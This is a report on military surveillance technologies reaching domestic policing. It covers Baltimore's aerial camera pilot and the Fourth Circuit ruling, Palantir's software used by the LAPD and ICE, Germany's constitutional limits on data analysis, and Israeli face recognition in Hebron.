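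Wartime data is more likely to have survived. DHS has screened refugees and visa applicants from Iraq and Afghanistan against the military's database, and the Automated Targeting System draws on more than a dozen federal systems. An Afghan whom soldiers once enrolled could therefore have a record that affects what an ICE officer sees today. Military data would then have reached domestic policing, even though the officer's app, Mobile Fortify, came from elsewhere. This remains unproven, because no Mobile Fortify result that relied on a military record has become public.

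Some of the people who use the app are certainly veterans. Roughly three in ten ICE employees are, though the agency has hired thousands of officers since 2025 and the share may have changed. This is far above veterans' share of the American workforce but close to their share of federal employees in general, because the government gives veterans preference in hiring. Some agents also carry rifles with suppressors and laser sights refined over decades of war, as the Marshall Project notes. Military experience may affect how agents behave during a raid, but it does not explain where they got the app. A designer or manager who had worked on BATS or HIIDE and later helped create Mobile Fortify would be better evidence of a military link, but no such person has been publicly identified.

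## Aerial video of whole cities, from Iraq to Baltimore

Unlike ICE's app, aerial video of whole cities can be traced from military to police use through a known engineer, Ross McNutt. According to Fortune (2016), McNutt developed a camera system for tracking insurgents in Iraq while he was an Air Force engineer. His company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, later flew similar cameras over American cities, and in 2020 it photographed much of Baltimore once a second during the day.

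### How to rewind a city

A wide-area system records everything below it, whereas a police helicopter's camera usually follows one car or watches one street. Analysts can therefore decide afterwards whom to follow. According to Digital Trends, the version that flew over Baltimore in 2016 used six wide-angle cameras on a small Cessna, each taking a picture every second. Software stitched the six pictures into one 192-megapixel image and sent it to the ground for storage.

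In 2020 each image covered about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres), according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). With 192 million pixels per image, each pixel covered a patch of ground about 66 centimetres across, roughly the size of a person seen from above, so people appeared as dots and cars as small blobs. The city's contract limited the resolution to this level, though the company could have taken sharper pictures.

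At that scale a pedestrian moves about two pixels between one image and the next, and a car at 30 miles an hour moves about 20. An analyst starts at the scene of a shooting, picks out the dots that left it, and steps forward through the images to see where they went or backward to see where they came from. Clouds and heavy traffic can make the analyst lose track of a dot. The images don't show faces or number plates, so the analyst also notes when a dot passed a street camera or licence plate reader and looks up what that device recorded.

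The military used the same technique to find people who planted roadside bombs. Its system, Angel Fire, came from the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Marines backed it after a 2006 demonstration in California, and it flew on four twin-engine planes, according to Nextgov's *Air Force continues advanced surveillance aircraft funding in Afghanistan* (2012). *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* (Zachary, 2009), an Air Force article, reports more than 600 missions in western Iraq in seven months of 2008. When a bomb exploded, crews could rewind the recording to help the Marines work out where the bomb had come from. Crews also watched protests so that commanders could spot trouble early.

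McNutt's system for Iraq was very probably Angel Fire, since the service, war and purpose match, although Zachary credits the two laboratories and doesn't name McNutt. His career is good evidence for the personnel route, because he developed the method for a war and then introduced it to police departments. The vendor route is less certain. The Pulitzer Center calls Baltimore's cameras "battlefield-developed", but that alone doesn't show they shared hardware or code with the ones in Iraq.

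### From Compton to a secret trial in Baltimore

Persistent Surveillance Systems tested its cameras in Compton, California; Dayton, Ohio; and Juárez, Mexico, where it looked for drug gangs. Dayton dropped the system after residents objected.

Baltimore's police avoided such objections by not telling residents about their surveillance flights. At first they didn't tell the mayor or the city council either. Linderman (2016) reported in *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city* that the plane flew about 100 times from January 2016 and took more than a million pictures in 314 hours. Journalists revealed the flights in August, and the police ended the programme after a public outcry. The public reacted only once the method was visible, as Coyne and Hall would expect.

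Private funding probably made the flights easier to keep secret. A Texas couple paid for them through a local foundation, so the police didn't have to ask the council for money.

The second attempt was public. In 2018 McNutt and two residents asked churches, businesses and neighbourhood groups for support. Michael Harrison, who became police commissioner in 2019, was sceptical at first but announced a six-month pilot that December. The city's Board of Estimates, which approves contracts, voted for it on 1 April 2020. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded it, initially with about $3.7 million.

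Under the contract, the planes could fly only in daylight. The city expected them to cover about 90% of Baltimore for 12 hours a day. Police could request analysis only for murders, attempted murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The company promised a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. It was to keep the images for 45 days.

A survey of almost 850 residents found some support for the pilot, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* (2020). By September the police had received 63 complaints, 43 of them about plane noise.

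### What six months of flying achieved

The pilot began with one plane on 1 May. A second joined nearly two months later, and the planned third never took part. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) counted 981 crimes of the four kinds by 20 August. Only 117 of them, or 12%, happened while a plane was watching that part of the city. The company worked on 107 cases, and the police compared the share they had closed by arrest with the share for all other cases:

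| Crime | Closed by arrest, with aerial analysis | Closed by arrest, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 16 of 99 (16.2%) |
| Shooting | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 20 of 197 (10.2%) |
| Armed robbery | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 66 of 448 (14.7%) |
| Carjacking | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| All | 19 of 107 (17.8%) | 124 of 874 (14.2%) |

The overall difference amounts to about four arrests, which could easily be due to chance. The groups also differed in that the cases without analysis included crimes at night, which may be harder to solve. Only 17 of the 22 homicides the company worked on had happened in view of a plane, so at least five came from other requests by detectives. If detectives made those requests when they already had a suspect's name or address, the figures would overstate how much the aerial analysis helped.

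RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) made a fairer comparison. It excluded crimes that police solved within a day, since most of those end in an arrest at or near the scene and need no aerial help. Among the rest, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated the programme may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes. The programme provided evidence in 10% of the crimes it was meant to help with.

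This is the best evidence that the planes helped, but cases were not randomly assigned to aerial analysis. Analysts could provide evidence only when they found something to track, and a suspect who drives past several street cameras may be easier to catch anyway. RAND also warned that it had not yet measured effects on the whole city. Criminals might have waited until dark, or detectives might have neglected cases without aerial images. Arnold Ventures funded both the pilot and RAND's research.

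At $3.7 million, 11 extra solved crimes would cost about $335,000 each. According to Techdirt's *Baltimore's Aerial Surveillance Program Has Logged 700 Flight Hours, One (1) Arrest* (2020), Harrison doubted during the pilot that the public would pay for the planes, which could cost $8 million a year. The headline's single arrest seems to conflict with the 19 cases closed by arrest in the police figures, but the pictures didn't necessarily lead to those arrests.

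The pilot took a lot of labour. The company had 15 to 25 analysts working in two shifts, seven days a week, and supported about 200 cases. If each analyst worked 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, that is 78 to 130 paid hours per case. The time spent working on each case was probably lower, because analysts must have spent some of those hours waiting for requests. The Policing Project (2020), which audited the pilot for the city, called the work laborious but thought the company always had enough staff to handle police requests.

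The same audit found that the police had gone beyond what they told the public. They had promised to track people to and from crime scenes, but they also made "supplemental requests" for other tracking. For one, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and followed the people who came and went. Another report traced a vehicle over three days, listing eleven stops and the driver's meetings with other people. The company also kept most of the images for longer than 45 days. If one picture was useful for any case, it kept that whole day's images of every neighbourhood in view.

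### When looking down counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have counted an observation as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For decades the Supreme Court gave people little protection from observation by aircraft. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew 1,000 feet above a fenced garden and saw marijuana plants. The Court held that this was not a search because anyone flying over could have seen the plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it also allowed officers to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet.

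The Supreme Court gave the home more protection from new devices in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Officers had pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court ruled that this was a search because the device was "not in general public use" and revealed details of the home that police could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

Under this test, *Kyllo* protects the home from a device while only soldiers and a few police forces own it, but that protection may disappear once shops sell the device to everyone. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called the criterion "somewhat perverse" for this reason. Cheap thermal cameras for phones now exist, as do consumer drones that can hover over a garden.

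Baltimore's planes filmed streets, so the more important cases were about tracking people in public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car using a radio beeper. The Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a trip that anyone could watch, but left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be treated differently. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had recorded a car's movements by GPS for 28 days. The Court decided the case on the narrower ground that police had trespassed by attaching the device, but five justices thought that monitoring for that long invaded privacy in itself.

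*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned that view into law. Police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records from his phone companies. The Court ruled that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even though each trip takes place in public. It stressed that the records let police trace past movements and that phone companies kept them on all their customers. The Court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

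### The ruling on Baltimore

Community activists sued before the planes took off. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen, so she was more likely than most people to appear in the pictures. A district judge refused to stop the pilot, and in November 2020 a three-judge appeals panel upheld that decision. The panel gave weight to Baltimore's crime rate and the novelty of the experiment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

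By the time the full court reheard the case in March 2021, a new mayor who opposed the flights had taken office in December, the police and the company had deleted about 86% of the images, and the city had cancelled the contract. On 24 June the court nevertheless ruled for the activists by eight votes to seven.

Chief Judge Roger Gregory's majority opinion followed *Carpenter* closely. The planes recorded everyone outdoors, and police could go back through at least 45 days of images to see where a suspect had been. The footage stopped at sunset, but phone records and GPS data had gaps too, and most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst who loses someone at sunset can often find them again in the morning. The location points in *Carpenter* placed the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, which is far less precise than a dot on a photograph.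 The judges also cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random location points were enough to identify 95% of them.

The majority concluded that police carry out a search when they access the images, and that doing so without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. It objected to the database of movements that the images made possible, so it didn't have to say that photographing a street from the air is itself a search.

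Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson began his dissent by arguing that an injunction would prevent nothing because the flights had stopped. The majority answered that the police still held images and reports from about 200 cases and could look at them at any time. Wilkinson also objected that the court had overturned a trial judge's findings on less than a hundred pages of evidence. The trial judge had found that the system could follow people only for short periods of at most twelve hours. The Policing Project's audit shows that this was wrong, but the audit was not in evidence and the majority said it did not rely on it. A trial would have established the facts more firmly, but those facts would probably have helped the activists.

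On the Fourth Amendment, Wilkinson asked how anonymous dots on public streets could deserve more protection than the private garden in *Ciraolo*. That would be a strong argument against banning the pictures, but none of the older aerial cases involved weeks of stored movements. He also compared the planes to the drunk-driving checkpoints that the Supreme Court allowed in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), where police stopped drivers they had no individual reason to suspect. But in 2000 the Court struck down checkpoints whose main purpose was ordinary crime control, which weakens the comparison.

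Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020, and police had cleared only 32% of the previous year's. Wilkinson's best argument is that if judges ban the planes, cities may turn to something more intrusive. Chicago already had at least 35,000 cameras on the ground, which officers could turn and zoom remotely. He also thought voters should decide, and Baltimore's had just elected a mayor who opposed the planes. But Gregory pointed out that a later mayor could bring them back.

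The judges were less evenly divided on privacy than on the outcome. Only five of the seven dissenters joined the part of Wilkinson's opinion that defended the planes under the Fourth Amendment. Judge Albert Diaz, who dissented because he thought the case was over, called the constitutional question a close one.

### Drones, Predators and automatic tracking

The ruling binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. Many police departments now send a small drone to an emergency call, often before an officer can get there. More than 1,000 American law enforcement and security agencies use drones from one company, Skydio, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline*. Skydio's drones have also flown in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. But the company started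 out selling drones to consumers, so this looks more like parallel development for military and police use than technology moving from war to policing.

The Baltimore ruling probably doesn't apply to a drone that films one emergency for twenty minutes. That flight is closer to the short trip in *Knotts* or the glance into the garden in *Ciraolo*. That could change if a department stored the video from thousands of flights and let officers search it for a particular person, since the department would then have a partial record of many people's movements.

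Federal agencies fly much larger drones. According to Responsible Statecraft, U.S. Customs and Border Protection used an MQ-9 to support federal officers at the 2025 Los Angeles protests. The Air Force has flown the same model for surveillance and air strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't stop Customs and Border Protection from flying it, because the agency is civilian. Defense One's *How Trump's DC takeover could supercharge surveillance* reports that authorities used MQ-9s and an RC-26B, a military reconnaissance plane, during the Washington protests of June 2020.

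The MQ-9 is a clearer example than Baltimore's cameras of military surveillance technology reaching domestic agencies through the company that sells it. General Atomics makes the aircraft for the military, and in 2022 it won a contract worth up to $528 million to supply the border agency.

The Baltimore ruling would be of limited help to the protesters, because *Carpenter* protects the whole of a person's movements over time and a drone that circles a march for an afternoon records one event. Protesters would have a better case if an agency followed them home or combined footage from several days. They could also argue that the flights discourage free speech, but *Laird v. Tatum* would require them to show a specific harm. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, has introduced a bill to bar the use of military-grade drones to watch protests, which would avoid the constitutional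 question.

Wilkinson relied on the fact that people had to follow the dots in Baltimore. *Carpenter* had described phone tracking as easy and cheap, whereas analysts in Baltimore needed hours to reconstruct a short stretch of someone's movements. If artificial intelligence follows the dots, that difference disappears and the aerial tracking looks more like the phone tracking in *Carpenter*. Police could also track everyone in view instead of choosing a few people after a crime.

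AI already does some of this work with cameras on the ground. The law professor Tokson (2025) explains in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that police in cities such as Chicago and New York can search recorded video for a car or an item of clothing without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of it. He suggests that courts might let police look back through such video without an individual warrant, but only after someone reports a crime, and only for places or people obviously connected with the crime. Lawmakers could further limit these searches to serious crimes. His rule would have allowed most of what Baltimore told the public it was doing, but probably not the two-day watch on the suspect's mother's house.

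The majority in the Baltimore case treated fixed cameras as less of a threat because each one generally records only part of a journey. *Carpenter* also did not call ordinary security cameras into question. But software that recognises the same person on thousands of cameras can join those parts into a track that shows the person's face and can continue after dark. By the majority's reasoning, police should need a warrant to look at that track.

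## Palantir's software, from war zones to police and immigration enforcement

Palantir Technologies, an American software company, worked for intelligence agencies and soldiers before it worked for police and immigration officers. Its programs combine separate records into searchable profiles. Police and ICE have also used them for targeting. Targeting means ranking or selecting people or places for action, which can range from a police stop to a military air strike.

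### From payment fraud to roadside bombs

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir with several colleagues in the early 2000s. PayPal had built software that helped its staff spot fraudsters among millions of payments, and Palantir's founders thought intelligence analysts could look for terrorists in much the same way. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, provided some of the early funding, and the company first intended its platform for national defence, according to the sociologist Brayne (2017), in *Big Data Surveillance*. Palantir developed the product for spies and soldiers before police bought it.

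In Iraq and Afghanistan, Marines, special forces and the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation used the software to look for the networks behind roadside bombs. A bomb might have a fingerprint on its tape and a phone number in its trigger. Analysts could check both against patrol reports, detainee records and the military's biometric files. If the print matched a man soldiers had scanned at a checkpoint, and his phone had called a known explosives supplier, a unit could raid the supplier.

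The Army had its own intelligence system and turned down some units' requests for Palantir's. In 2016 Palantir sued, and a federal judge ruled that the Army had failed to properly consider commercial products, which the law required. The Army later bought the software. Soldiers had praised it mainly for being easier to use. No public study has established how many bombings it prevented.

### How a passenger becomes a lead

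Palantir's main product for governments, Gotham, is link analysis software. Engineers first convert the records from each source into common types of objects, such as people, vehicles and events. Users can then merge records that seem to describe the same person into a single profile, which still shows where each fact came from.

Some of the data in the Los Angeles police's system comes from field interview cards, which officers fill in when they stop someone. A card has space for the person's address, car, gang ties and companions, and the software tags it with the time and place. If an officer stops a driver and writes down his passenger's name, the software links her to the driver, the car and that street corner. If a licence plate reader records the car near a robbery months later, a detective who looks up the car will also find the passenger. She becomes a lead, although nobody saw her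 at the robbery and she may not have been in the car since.

Brayne uses the term "secondary surveillance network" for people whom police track only through their connections to suspects, as The New Rambler Review's *Nightmarish Implements* explains. One police supervisor told her that he recorded all the personal information he could get, because it became useful later "in ways you could never even imagine".

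### A free trial in New Orleans

New Orleans began using Palantir in 2012 as part of the mayor's campaign against murder. Analysts used data including records of who had been arrested with whom to estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised the resulting database for its "threat scores" (Feng and Stanley, 2026, *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*).

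Palantir charged New Orleans nothing, so the city council had no purchase to approve. Some council members learned of the arrangement only when the journalist Ali Winston revealed it in The Verge in February 2018. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks. Baltimore's police had similarly kept their first surveillance flights from the council there, with a donor paying for them.

### Operation LASER's points

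Southern California's fusion centre, where local and federal agencies share intelligence, began using Palantir in 2009. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) followed in 2011, and that September it launched Operation LASER to reduce gun violence. By 2018 the programme had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas.

One part of LASER sent patrols to places with a lot of gun crime, and the other ranked people. Analysts read arrest reports and interview cards, checked people's histories in Palantir and other systems, and gave each person points. The 12 people with the most points in each area became its "chronic offenders", according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Officers got a bulletin with each offender's photograph, address, car and recent police contacts.

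Two hypothetical men illustrate the original rules. Porter is on probation and the police list him as a gang member, but he has no record of violence. Lee is on parole after a violent crime and has been arrested with a handgun.

| Criterion | Points | Porter | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Violent crime on record | 5 | 0 | 5 |
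| Police contacts in the past two years | 1 each | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 15 |

Suppose Lee's 15 points give him the twelfth and last place on the list. Officers then stop Porter for jaywalking and again for not using his turn signal, both examples an officer gave Brayne. Porter now has 16 points and takes Lee's place. His picture goes up in the roll-call room, and patrols start looking out for him. Each stop counts for two years, so if they stop him once a month, his contact points will climb to 24 and his total to 34. The other four criteria add up to at most 20, so Porter, without any new arrest, would outrank an armed and violent gang member on parole whom the police had never stopped.

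Brayne describes this as a feedback loop, in which stops are both a cause and a result of high scores. The loop's strength depended on which contacts added points. An officer told her that every police contact added one point, but department staff told the inspector general that they counted only cards that mentioned a gun. No document settled which account was right. Under the staff's account, Porter's jaywalking would have added no points.

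Most chronic offenders in the database had fewer than five contacts recorded, but several had between 20 and 45, which suggests that practice varied. It is hard to believe that anyone had 45 gun-related encounters in two years and was still on the street, so some areas were probably counting ordinary stops. But for most people on the list, stops contributed less than a single gang label did. The loop probably mattered most for the few people whom police stopped constantly, and for people near the cut-off, like Porter.

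In 2017 the department changed two of the rules, giving five points for every arrest for a violent crime and every incident with a gun in the past two years, so stops counted for less. But the rules didn't specify how to treat an arrest that never led to a conviction, so a mistaken arrest could add as many points as five stops.

The standard bulletin made clear that being on the list was not a legal reason to stop anyone. Other guidance from the programme was looser, stating that officers who saw a chronic offender "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go" and that stops should be legal "in many situations".

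### What Brayne saw

Brayne spent two and a half years doing fieldwork with the LAPD. She interviewed or observed 75 people, went out with patrols and sat with analysts as they answered detectives' questions. Because divisions adopted the software at different times, she could watch some of them before and after they started using it.

Officers told her they had adopted the points partly for legal protection, because they needed a way to pick out the worst offenders without appearing to target people by race or keep a list of gang members. Undercover officers watched some of the highest scorers every day. One officer described greeting a man by name the first time they met, so the man would know the police were on to him.

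She concluded that the points mostly quantified judgements officers had already been making. She thought the bigger changes were that police databases now included people who had never dealt with the police, and drew on data from institutions that had nothing to do with crime. According to a review in Jotwell, her later book also describes many occasions when tools such as plate readers were "plainly useful".

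The programme looks less intensive in the inspector general's findings than in Brayne's interviews. Nearly 30% of the 637 people in the database had no police activity recorded after they were listed. When officers tried to find someone for a probation check or a conversation, they failed about 70% of the time. Both accounts may be right, since Brayne described a division committed to the programme, while the inspector general examined records from the whole city, including areas that did very little.

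### Why the programme ended

A local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argued that the department's tools relied on data from racial profiling and singled out poor people and people of colour, Courthouse News reported. After a public meeting in July 2018, the department suspended the chronic offender list and the police commission ordered a review.

The inspector general found that areas ran the programme inconsistently. Of the eight areas his staff visited, two ignored the points and five accepted informal suggestions from officers. In the database, 112 people had no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, although the programme was meant to focus on the most violent people in each area.

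The active list was 53% Latino and 31% Black, close to the shares among people arrested for violent crimes (49% and 34%). But the coalition complained that racial profiling had distorted the police data itself, and comparing the list with arrests can't show whether it had.

The evidence that LASER reduced crime was also weak. In Newton, the first area to try it, homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. These figures come from a study by the department's research partner, which had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 of its funding. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% in LASER's patrol zones and by 4% outside them. The patrol figures were also unreliable, because up to a third of the hours that police appeared to spend in the zones came from cars in zones that included a police building.

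In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the chronic offender programme and told the commission that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019). He did not end the department's use of Palantir.

Los Angeles is only partly a case of military technology moving into policing. The software came from a military and intelligence supplier, but the department and its research partner devised the points system under a Justice Department grant for police forces. Scoring offenders was also an old civilian practice. Brayne notes that the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a model in 1928 to predict which parolees would reoffend. A clerk could have calculated LASER's scores by hand from index cards, though much more slowly.

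### What ICE bought

Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system, or ICM, since 2014. According to Feng and Stanley, who work for the ACLU, agents can use it to search records from several agencies, including the FBI, and find a person's relatives, jobs, schools, phone records and home address. They can also add their own material, such as files from a seized phone. The system also includes citizens, who can be prosecuted too and "thus are a part of ICM", according to an ICE funding document.

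In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to extend the system into a new platform, ImmigrationOS. Under the contract, the platform is meant for choosing whom to arrest and deport, tracking people who leave the country or overstay a visa, and managing each deportation from start to finish. Procurement records also mention "complete target analysis of known populations", according to 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*. A prototype was due in September 2025, and the contract runs until September 2027.

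These documents are good evidence of what ICE ordered, but not of what Palantir delivered. At a press briefing covered in Siliconeer's *Battlefield to Border*, a policy analyst said that ImmigrationOS analyzes patterns in people's lives so that agents can anticipate where they will go. The contract terms that Feng and Stanley describe mention that the platform may use artificial intelligence, but not that it would predict people's movements.

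### ELITE's map of leads

More is known about how officers use another Palantir tool, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described it from internal ICE material and an official's testimony. Officers see a map with a pin for each potential target. Clicking a pin shows the person's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration file number, and a "confidence score" for their address. Officers can also select several people at once by drawing a shape on the map, according to Particle.news's summary of the user guide.

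The addresses come from sources including the immigration service, the Department of Health and Human Services and, probably, a commercial database called CLEAR. The health department runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so the address a patient gave a clinic may have helped ICE to find her.

According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*, a deportation officer identified as JB compared ELITE to Google Maps in sworn testimony in an Oregon case. He said that officers preferred places with many pins and would not go to a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lived there.

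This preference makes sense for officers who want to make arrests, but it can lead them to act on poor data. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, and an apartment block has ten pins with scores of 40%. If the ten addresses are independent, the chance that at least one target lives there is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. But on average six of the ten addresses would be wrong, so officers who knocked on all ten doors would disturb an average of six households unnecessarily. It isn't publicly known whether the scores are accurate probabilities.

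ICE agents testified that the app showed how many people in an area had an "immigration nexus", a category that covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including immigrants who have since become citizens. A dense cluster of pins therefore may not mean that many people there can be deported.

Neither Palantir nor DHS answered questions from Fortune (2026) about how ICE uses ELITE. In its public inventory of AI systems, DHS describes the tool's AI as fairly limited and promises that people will check the results. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that the company's products protect civil liberties by ensuring that "the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen". Software can restrict and record what each user looks at, but the customer sets the rules, so these controls would not stop ICE from using health department addresses if the government allowed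 it.

The claim that ELITE itself began as a wartime tool rests on inference. Juan Sebastián Pinto, a former Palantir employee, said at the same press briefing that the company's tools grew out of military tracking and counterinsurgency. He is well placed to know the company's culture, but he produced no manual or code. ICE's contract describes ICM as based on Palantir's own product, already configured for the agency, which supports the idea of a shared platform. The contract is also evidence of more than ten years of work specifically for ICE. Proving ELITE's wartime origin would require evidence that Palantir first built its map or its address scores for soldiers.

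### Observers in the case system

The lawsuit by ICE observers in Maine has produced evidence that agents used the case system to keep records on people watching them. The four plaintiffs had observed or filmed immigration agents during an operation that began in January 2026. The government's lawyers first told the court that the case concerned a few officers whose threats were empty and against policy. In March Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order. He had seen no evidence that a database of protesters existed or that the agents were following an informal policy set by their leaders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026).

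The plaintiffs then obtained internal records and questioned officials under oath. In October they asked for an injunction in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). An agent known as J.C. had phoned one plaintiff, Carlyn Williams, to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. According to the motion, he also classified her in an investigative database, which led officers to detain her and her spouse at the border. The category he chose is blacked out. He tried and failed to create a similar record for another plaintiff, Elinor Hilton, and listed other observers for being "professional protestors".

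The plaintiffs want the court to order the government to archive Williams's records in ICM and in TECS, a border-screening database. This is strong evidence that Palantir's case system held a record about an observer. According to the motion, agents routinely collected images of observers' faces and number plates and created investigative records about them. Its summary doesn't include a claim that the pictures went into ICM, though they may have, since agents can upload files to the system. Much of the evidence is sealed or redacted, and on 23 October the Portland Press Herald asked the court to make it public, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

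The testimony also undermines the government's claim that the agents broke policy. A witness speaking for the department testified that agents who had led observers back to the observers' own homes were acting within their authority. ICE still denies having a database of protesters. But its former head told Congress in a letter that it gathers information about anyone it suspects may have broken the law, which could include some protesters (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). Both statements could be true if ICE keeps the observers' records among those of ordinary suspects. The government has asked Woodcock to dismiss the case.

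### Germany's constitutional limit

Police in the German state of Hesse began using Gotham in 2017, under the name hessenDATA. It searches police files that cover witnesses and victims as well as suspects. Hesse and Hamburg passed laws allowing this kind of analysis, but on 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled the key provisions of both unconstitutional.

The judges relied on the right to informational self-determination, which the court had recognised in a 1983 case about the census. This right gives people a say in how the state uses data about them. Even if the police collected two records lawfully, combining them interferes with the right again, because the combination can reveal something that neither record did alone.

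The data and the method determine how serious the interference is. Looking for one address in the files of convicted burglars is fairly minor. Searching everybody's records for suspicious patterns, or letting software rate how dangerous people are, is much more serious. When the interference is serious, the court allowed analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Legislators may set a lower threshold if they strictly limit the data and the methods.

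The two states had done neither. Their laws let police analyse almost any data by almost any method to prevent a long list of crimes, even without signs of a specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police there had not yet used. It let Hesse keep using its provision under stricter conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

Under this test, a German version of LASER would probably be unlawful, because its analysts would search the records of a whole district to see who ranked highest before they had any reason to expect a particular crime. Police could be allowed to search the same files for the associates of a man who was apparently planning an attack. Los Angeles dropped its list because of public pressure and a critical audit, and a later police chief could bring something like it back, whereas a German state would first have to pass a law that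 met the court's conditions.

Several states have since tried to do so. Hesse rewrote its law in July 2023 and kept the software. Bavaria began using its own version, called VeRA, in 2024, and North Rhine-Westphalia was already using Palantir before the ruling. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract in March 2025, months before its parliament passed a law allowing police to use the software. The Society for Civil Rights, which organised the original case, has filed new complaints against the laws in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. It argues that they still let police analyse data about people who have done nothing to attract suspicion.

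## Face recognition in the West Bank and Gaza, and its use by police

The German ruling on Gotham protects people whom the police have no reason to suspect, but the Israeli army's Wolf Pack database is meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the occupied West Bank. Soldiers can search it by face. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes the army's systems in detail, drawing on interviews with Palestinian residents and on testimony that soldiers gave to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans.

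### Checkpoints and patrols in Hebron

| System | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Pack | The army | Stores Palestinians' photographs, permits, relatives and number plates, and whether the authorities want them |
| Blue Wolf | Soldiers on patrol | A phone app that photographs a face and brings up the person's Wolf Pack record |
| Red Wolf | Soldiers at checkpoints in Hebron | Scans people's faces and uses stored records to determine whether they may pass |
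| Mabat 2000 | The Israel Police in Jerusalem's Old City | Links thousands of street cameras and can recognise faces |

Soldiers use the Blue Wolf app to check whether to detain the person in front of them, Shezaf wrote in the newspaper Haaretz, summarising a 2021 Washington Post investigation. Commanders told soldiers to register as many Palestinians as they could, and the app ranked units by the number of pictures they took. The battalion with the highest score won prizes, according to Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*. The contest rewards soldiers for photographing whoever is easiest to stop.

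The Red Wolf face recognition software runs at checkpoints in H2, the part of Hebron under full Israeli control. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live there, and only the Palestinians have to use the checkpoints. If the software finds no record of someone, it enrols their face, but the person can't pass. It can also turn away people wanted for questioning. Eyad, a resident, said that soldiers can tell you your name isn't in the database, "as simple as that", and keep you from your own house.

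When Red Wolf misses a match at a Hebron checkpoint, it can stop a resident from getting home, whereas a missed match in a police scan of a crowd lets a wanted person walk past. If the software failed to recognise a registered resident once in 100 crossings, someone who crossed twice a day would be refused about once every 50 days, unless a soldier intervened. Raising the match threshold, the usual remedy for false matches, would make these refusals more common.

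Nobody outside the army knows Red Wolf's error rate. One commander said soldiers had to train the software until it could recognise faces without their help, so a person was still checking at that stage. From 2019 the army summoned residents to be photographed, and those who refused lost access to their homes, according to residents and aid workers.

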